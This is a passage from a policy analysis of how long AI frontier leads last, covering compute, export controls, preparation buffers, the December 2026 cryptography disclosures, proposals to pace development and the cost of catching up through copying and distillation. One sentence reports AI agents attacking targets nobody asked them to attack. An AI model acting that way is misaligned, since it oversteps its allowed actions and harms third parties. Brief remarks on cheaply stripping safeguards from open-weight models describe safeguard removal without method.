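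Amodei's case for controls depends on something like this view. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but probably not millions, so well-enforced controls would determine whether China had such systems at all. Amodei was right about at least the scale of construction. The largest known AI data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

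Amodei also suggested that a temporary lead could become lasting, because the leader's AI would help build its successor. In the formula, the leader's G would rise above the follower's. This is a much stronger claim than the one Pilz and colleagues make, and it needs separate evidence.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, holds the controls to a lower standard. It says they were built to "slow, shrink, and degrade" Chinese progress, not to stop it. It points out that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, which makes it hard to assemble and maintain a large cluster. That is a good point, but the paper also treats both the black market and the late arrival of Chinese models as proof that the controls work. It never says how long a delay the controls should cause, so it is hard to see what result would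 count as failure.

A country's advantage in chips also produces a lead only if one of its developers has more chips than its foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had five times as many advanced AI chips as China, yet its scenario had China only three to six months behind through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* explains that American chips are spread among many companies, whereas China might concentrate most of its own in one national project. The leading American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. At ninefold growth, the formula gives a lag of two to four months.

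Anthropic restated the compute view in 2026 and gave three reasons why Chinese models remain close to American ones: talented staff, loopholes in the controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. All three reduce R, so a government cannot lengthen the lead by counting the chips that cross the border.

Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model can run at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is the ability to deploy many more "AI workers", which the concern with matching models overlooks. A country with ten times the computing power of another could run roughly ten times as many copies of an equally good model, and cheaper training would not narrow that gap. Extra compute can also make each worker better, because reasoning models improve when they reason for longer, as the early 2025 article in Just Security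 noted.

This is a strong argument about competition between states, but a lead in computing power offers little protection against a small criminal group, which may need only a few copies of a model.

### Diminishing returns

Extra compute preserves a useful lead only while extra performance is worth having. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spent a billion dollars on the problem today would have almost no advantage over a student. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and accept that followers catch up once leaders reach it.

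Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar could happen to language models in general. They start from a published relationship between training compute C and a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

In this projection, the loss never falls below 1.7, however much compute a developer uses. A leader increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, while a follower always spends $1,000 per model. Both benefit from the same gains in chips and algorithms, worth about 3.9-fold a year. The leader pulls away at first, but the gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks as both approach the same minimum loss. The timing is very sensitive to the assumed relationship between compute and loss, and an older version of it delays the peak to about ten years.

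This result is compatible with the lag formula. With these growth rates, the follower is about nine years behind the leader after ten years, but the gap in loss is less than half what it was at its peak. Diminishing returns make the leader's head start matter less, even though they don't help the follower reach the same level any sooner.

Whether the gap in loss is the right thing to measure is another matter, and Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper that shares authors with the earlier one, set out exactly when the result holds. Let P(C) be performance as a function of effective compute. Take two developers who start with C₀ and whose effective compute grows by factors of *b* and *a* a year, where *b* is larger. Their performance converges if

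P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows.

The gap always closes when P has an upper limit, as a percentage score does. If P has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. If P grows faster than that, the leader keeps an advantage forever.

The same skill can fall on either side of that line. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer no longer has an advantage against humans, but more compute may still win a match between two chess programs. Likewise, a cheap model will eventually be as good as an expensive one for help with one-hour programming tasks, because neither can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, but programmers who want to hand over the longest task possible will keep paying for the best model.

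Many dangerous capabilities resemble the one-hour task, because the danger begins at a fixed level of performance. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for these capabilities, controls on compute delay the follower but cannot hold it back permanently. Hacking is harder to classify. Reproducing a known software flaw is a fixed task, but attacking a network whose defenders have their own AI is a contest, which the stronger side may keep winning.

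They also caution that convergence can take a long time and that leaders may pull further ahead before it begins. A policy for the next three years could therefore rely on the lead even though it will eventually disappear.

### Unequal gains

A count of chips is an unreliable measure of R because developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use them. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers of smaller models get up to 61 times as much out of each operation as others. Even within a single company, after allowing for release date, a model near the top of the range is 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Either difference could outweigh a tenfold advantage in chips. DeepSeek's estimated efficiency was only 2.3 times that of small developers, compared with about 60 times for Microsoft.

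Computing power accumulated under an old method can also be a poor guide to who can adopt a new one, as it was with reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Ho's speculative figure for o1 is ten times that. At most of the published rates, a tenfold gap should have meant a lag of seven months to a year, but DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

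Some efficiency gains favour whoever has the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer in one experiment was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues, a leader with ten times as many chips as a rival has more than ten times the effective compute. But the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, and frontier models use more than ten million times as many.

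Leaders may also find such improvements first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test. Leaders can keep their findings secret. Some also design their own chips, which probably cost them less than renting chips would.

Copying helps followers more than leaders, but Ho points out that leaders also read followers' papers and hire their researchers. The main exception is distillation, which a leader cannot use to catch up because it has no stronger model to distil from. Even a follower who copies a method at once has to spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leader makes further progress. Ho concludes that followers can narrow a tenfold gap several-fold but probably cannot close it. If that is right, more compute will usually keep the leader in front, though often by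 only a few months.

### Using the lead

Even a secure lead protects people only if the leader uses it. Pilz and colleagues note that without rigorous testing, a developer may not discover a dangerous ability in its own model until after the public has it. If the lag is five months and the leader takes four to discover that its model can break into power grids, the power companies have one month to prepare, or no time at all if the leader has published the model's weights.

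Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leader's better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Developers may not do this unless governments pay them to, and the defending AI may need access to sensitive networks whose owners are reluctant to let it in. In biology, even a very capable model of proteins might fail to find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

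## The view that a lead only buys time to prepare

Some writers treat this kind of preparation as the main purpose of a lead. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, so they ask when each one will spread and what defenders can finish before then.

Even supporters of chip controls accept much of this view. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defends governing AI through chips at length, partly because so few companies can make them, but lists better algorithms and hardware among the limits of the approach. Controls on computing power may therefore influence when a capability spreads, but not whether it does. Some dangerous specialised models may also need too little computing power for chip controls to affect them.

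Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controlling who builds and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want governments to also work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung worked on both papers, and evidently saw no conflict between controlling chips and preparing for when the controls stop working.

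### Toner's case against nonproliferation

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI may soon make hugely harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But Toner denies that the only answer is to keep models that enable such attacks out of reach indefinitely.

Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI resembles that world, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls on a fixed AI capability would therefore become more intrusive and less effective every year.

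Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability becomes widely available, to build defences. Governments can lengthen this period with limited controls that delay wide availability, and with better forecasting that lets defenders start before the capability exists. Toner supports limited controls, including the current practice of keeping the best models closed until open equivalents appear months or years later.

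Toner also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two before developers openly release new capabilities. Much of the disagreement is then about how long controls can work and how much intrusion they justify.

### People who think controls do harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hostile to controls. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nonproliferation concentrates AI in a few companies, so that one failure can affect everyone who depends on them. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whoever has the models. They would put most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, but an email filter can check the sender and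 the links.

Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists the burdens of nuclear nonproliferation, including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments would risk similar burdens with AI, where controls would be harder to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise treats restrictions on open models as harmful in themselves.

Restrictions could backfire if, as in Commey's model, ordinary defenders wait longer than sophisticated attackers for a substitute. That risk depends on the type of restriction. A ban on publishing weights could deprive a hospital's security staff of a tool they need, but export controls on chips would not. A developer can also withhold a model from the public and still give defenders access to it. The case against restricting open models is therefore a poor reason to abandon chip controls.

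### How a buffer works

Suppose a leading developer trains a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. The developer's own testers are likely to learn this first, if they test for it. They can then warn the software's makers, who write fixes that hospitals have to install. Meanwhile, followers are training their own models. Once one of them publishes an equally capable model, attackers can use it to search for any flaws that remain.

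A simple model shows what matters. Let L be the lag in months, and let d be the months the leader takes to discover the capability and warn defenders. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still open when the capability spreads is

(1/2)^((L − d)/h).

The rows below start from a lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models. The other numbers are hypothetical.

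| Case | L | d | h | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Lag two months longer | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6% |
| Repairs twice as fast | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Leader slow to test its model | 7 | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| Defenders start five months before the model exists | 7 | −5 | 2 | 1.6% |

Doubling the speed of repairs helps as much here as lengthening the lag from seven months to thirteen. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the leader would have to triple its compute advantage to gain those six months. Paying hospitals to install updates faster might be much cheaper.

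The model overstates how quickly defenders can make repairs, because real repairs slow down once only the oldest and most neglected machines remain. An early forecast is less useful for unknown flaws, because nobody can fix a flaw before finding it, although hospitals can still hire staff and replace old equipment. Toner points out that a buffer can also vanish without warning, because somebody might invent a technique that makes AI models already in circulation much better at hacking.

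By the summer of 2026, AI companies themselves were saying there was little time to prepare. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter saying there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put that window at months and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

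### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

The clearest case so far of developers trying to create such a buffer concerns the cryptography that protects internet traffic. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

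Anthropic had been much more open when no system in use was at risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release the company had restricted. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in production. On 30 November the company also published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the newest encryption. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) says the lattice attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use.

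Defenders were unusually lucky in December because replacement cryptography already existed. The US standards agency NIST had published its first "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, in 2024, and the joint statement said the new weaknesses do not affect them. Organisations therefore have to install new cryptography but not invent it. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had said there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing its algorithms.

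But the world was changing its encryption slowly. Governments had set deadlines running to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*). On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Officials saw no immediate threat, although researchers expect the attacks to improve (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier.

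Even two of the world's most capable technology companies may therefore need almost seven months from the announcement to finish, and most other organisations will probably take longer. Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, but that lag began when the companies made their discoveries, before they announced them. The companies are keeping the discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the buffer remains.

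The disclosures are also evidence against relying on secrecy for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so neither can assume it will be the last to do so. Announcing that the weaknesses exist helps rivals by showing that a search can succeed, much as the Soviets knew that an atomic bomb would work. Recommending post-quantum standards as the remedy also suggests where to look. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because organisations will not hurry to replace their cryptography unless somebody tells them why.

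Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued the day before the announcement that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cited this argument have their own interest in continuing the research. Still, the two independent discoveries support Goldwasser's point that containment can't be assumed.

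Extra time to prepare cannot protect encrypted messages that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). If they later learn to break the encryption, they can read those messages even if the sender has since upgraded. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so careless purchases during that time can leave defenders worse off.

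### Using the lead to slow down

A developer can also use a lead to spend more time on its next model. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that safety work needed time to keep up. OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

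In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. They could keep doing research with older models during the wait, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström thought this was absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

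A wait of two or three months fits within a seven-month lag, but each major new model requires another wait, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day rule by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland calls the numbers highly uncertain.

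If a follower is seven months behind and ignores the rule, a four-month delay would leave the leader three months ahead. The leader would keep more of its lead if the follower mostly copies, because slowing the leader would then slow the follower too. But a delay of a year or two, which Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk, is longer than the lead itself. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, under which developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. An unrestrained follower seven months behind could then start using an equally good model for that research two months before the leader.

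Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. Such an agreement looked far off in September. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that President Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy.

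Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its more important advantage is computing power. Parrack estimates that America has nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That might let the American lab do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and still match its rival's pace with part of its compute. Parrack accepts that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights or copy secrets overnight, and would use some of the extra time to improve the labs' security.

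Slowing down can leave less time to prepare defences. If the leader reaches a dangerous capability four months later and the follower still arrives on the original date, defenders have four months less to work with the leader's model. Amodei's rule partly avoids this problem because it restricts only the use of a new model for building better AI, so the developer can let defenders use the model during the wait.

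### Harms that nobody can patch

An engineered virus is much harder to prepare for than a software flaw, because people's bodies can't be sent an update. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed at record speed, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first emergency authorisation in Britain. In the model above, if defenders need two years to do half of the remaining work, a seven-month lag with one month lost to testing leaves 84 percent of that work undone. A virus released in a single successful attack could also spread everywhere, whereas a hospital that has fixed its software is safer even if others have not.

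Toner proposes starting early and relying on defences that do not depend on knowing the pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and monitor for outbreaks. Some of this is possible within months, but broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, which Toner also suggests, would probably take years.

Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them. By December 2026, governments had had more than a year and a half to act on that forecast. Amodei wrote in June that biological risks might soon follow the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and complained that legislation moves very slowly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that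 Amodei wanted government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. This risk is a good reason to keep the most dangerous biological capabilities closed for longer than hacking tools, since defenders against biological attacks need more time and have less use for the capabilities themselves. If a small specialised model turned out to be enough for such an attack, chip controls would contribute little, but screening DNA orders would still obstruct the attacker.

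## What followers spend and what they save by copying

The time defenders have depends partly on how much a follower must spend to catch up. The best-known cost figure is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. That is a reasonable estimate for the final training run, but a company starting from nothing would have needed far more money to repeat what DeepSeek did.

### What the DeepSeek figure covers

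According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000 chip-hours.

All this would keep the whole cluster busy for about 57 days. But a company that does research needs chips all year, and renting the cluster for a year at the same $2 per chip per hour would cost $36 million. Buying it would cost about $61 million, at a hypothetical $30,000 for each chip and its share of the servers and cabling. DeepSeek also had other hardware, including older A100 chips that it used for experiments.

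Post-training V3 cost just $10,000, partly because DeepSeek had already paid for some of the work. That figure excludes the cost of training the R1-series model that V3 learned from and the cost of V2, the earlier model on which DeepSeek had tested the two main parts of V3's design.

The price of R1 is even easier to misread because it excludes the cost of the model R1 was built on. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that turning V3's base model into R1 cost $294,000: $202,000 for an experimental version called R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 itself and $10,000 for creating training examples. Anyone without a model like V3 would have had to pay for one too, bringing the total to about $5.9 million.

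DeepSeek also tried several approaches that failed. Its training method produced no meaningful improvement in two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Scoring each step of the model's reasoning was not worth the extra computing, and a search technique borrowed from the Go program AlphaGo did not scale up. The $294,000 covers none of these attempts. Since DeepSeek published them, the next developer can avoid paying to repeat them.

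### What it costs to find out what works

Two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last two columns come from multiplying out the paper's percentages.

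| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, synthetic data and models the company never released. If DeepSeek divided its spending in similar proportions, V3 and R1 together would have cost between $26 million and $61 million in computing, excluding salaries.

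The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid for them. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run figure comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from outside suppliers.

A follower that learns from the leaders which ideas work should skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its money on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. But the share spent on final runs could stay the same even if copying saved a great deal, since a follower might need both fewer experiments and a smaller final run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's.

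These sums are still far beyond a small criminal group, but many companies and most governments could afford them. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model that was competitive with strong open-weight models in English and Korean tests. Its developers pre-trained it on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in about 70 days. At a hypothetical $5 per chip-hour, the pre-training would cost $4.3 million.

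### Compute and capability

Counting operations avoids guessing what each company pays for chips. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Eight points on the index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
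| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
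| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later, with about one-eleventh of the compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the models may be equally capable, but Epoch AI labels the estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score three months later with an eighth of the compute. This comparison is more reliable because Epoch AI is more confident in the compute estimates for both models.

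Some of this saving comes from training later. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance two- to sixfold a year, any developer that waited as long as Moonshot did would need 1.4 to 2.3 times less compute to match GPT-5. That leaves a factor of about five to eight unexplained. The same calculation for R1 and Claude leaves a factor of five to seven. Copying may account for much of the rest, but so may the followers' own ideas, or abilities of the American models that the index doesn't measure.

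Leaders can also be inefficient. Grok 4 may have used more than 80 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, yet it scored slightly lower. OpenAI's open-weight model scored five points below Alibaba's Qwen3, which used about the same compute. A follower that looks ten times as efficient as one leader may look only twice as efficient as another, so comparing a single pair of models gives weak evidence of how efficient followers are.

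Meanwhile the followers' training runs are growing. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each token and each parameter active in processing it:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. It then trained the model on about 15 trillion more tokens to make *Kimi K2.5* (2026), bringing the total to 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

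DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the larger version of V4 has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At V3's price per operation, V4's pre-training would have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek places the model three to six months behind the frontier, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, places it about eight months behind.

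The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4, training K3 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as GPT-4. At DeepSeek V3's cost per operation, that much pre-training would have cost about $33 million. Even so, K3 scored below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own tests, according to Tom's Hardware.

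That would make K3's pre-training about six times as expensive as V3's was a year and a half earlier. $33 million is still cheap by American standards, but staying close to the frontier costs a follower more with each generation. Some of the increase may reach customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sold R1 as a discount substitute, but Moonshot did not sell K3 that way. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

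Once a developer has paid for pre-training, it can release several models from it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, is K3 with further post-training. It is no larger than K3 but scored 3.5 points higher on a set of Japanese financial exams, according to *JFinBench* (2026). As with R1, a quoted price for K3.1 Pro might cover only the further post-training.

### Very cheap replications

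In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere reproduced some of what reasoning models do by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. Training the resulting model, s1, took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. On some competition mathematics, s1 beat o1-preview, the first reasoning model OpenAI released.

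A team at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $450 on Sky-T1. The team started from the same Qwen model and trained it on 17,000 examples, mostly written by another of Alibaba's models. Another Berkeley project, TinyZero, applied R1-Zero's method of trial and error to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, without using examples from another model. The model learned to check its own work in a number puzzle, and the project cost under $30.

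All three started from a model that Alibaba had already trained and given away. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took and over 100,000 times as many as s1's chips could have performed in 26 minutes. The new training mostly taught the model to use knowledge it already had by reasoning at length before answering.

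These projects are therefore much better evidence of what someone can do with a published model than of what a frontier model costs. A group that could never afford pre-training can add a narrow skill to a published model for a few hundred dollars, or remove a safeguard. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

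### Inventing faster than the leaders

Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers three ways for a developer to make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute: inventing better methods, reimplementing the leader's ideas, and training on the leader's outputs. Of these, only inventing better methods can put a follower ahead of the leader.

Followers do invent things. One of DeepSeek's best-known methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In reinforcement learning a model tries a problem and learns from a reward. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will go. With GRPO, the model instead writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1's case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r* with the others:

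advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The developer no longer has to train or run the second model. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) credits R1's efficiency mainly to changes in reinforcement learning, not to copying from American competitors.

A shortage of compute may encourage such work. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). Ho adds that a leader with an enormous training run has more to lose from a risky new design, so it may prefer a proven one.

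But leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho also points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the laws that predict how models improve with scale.

Moonshot AI says K3's new design and training recipes made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain is substantial, but it is near the bottom of the field's range of two- to sixfold a year. It might keep Moonshot from falling further behind, but it doesn't suggest that the company is inventing faster than its American rivals.

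### Reimplementing the leaders' ideas

A follower can also rebuild what a leader has shown to be possible. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academics knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, probably with about half the compute. It scored about 80 percent in a standard competition, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

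Several developers likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Ho has heard that Anthropic did so about two weeks after the announcement. If this hearsay is true, another rich American company copied the idea long before the Chinese followers released their versions. Reimplementing an idea may spread it quickly without changing the order in which companies reach the next one.

The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai also suggests that copying ideas saves less than one might expect. Both could read DeepSeek's papers and study American models, yet they still spent most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. Papers often leave out details needed to make an idea work, such as the right mix of data, so followers still have to find them by experiment.

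### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation lets a follower gain some of a leader's discoveries without repeating the work. The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, where Guo and colleagues used R1 as the teacher and smaller Qwen and Llama models as students. They fine-tuned the students on 800,000 examples, most of them problems with R1's reasoning and answers written out. The training didn't use R1's weights or the probabilities R1 gave to other possible words. Customers of a closed model can collect similar text, although the developer may hide the full reasoning.

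| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scored little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Small models can learn how to work through problems, but they have less room for the scientific knowledge that GPQA tests. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about biological weapons, though the 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's score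 and runs on a single data-centre chip.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning alone. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher, and the model scored 47 percent on AIME and 55 percent on GPQA. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that small models need enormous computing power to learn by trial and error and may still do worse than distilled ones.

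How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. From these student models, Ho estimates that it cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score a hundredfold or more. Neither figure applies to a model that has to be good at everything. For that kind of model, Ho uses the example of Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

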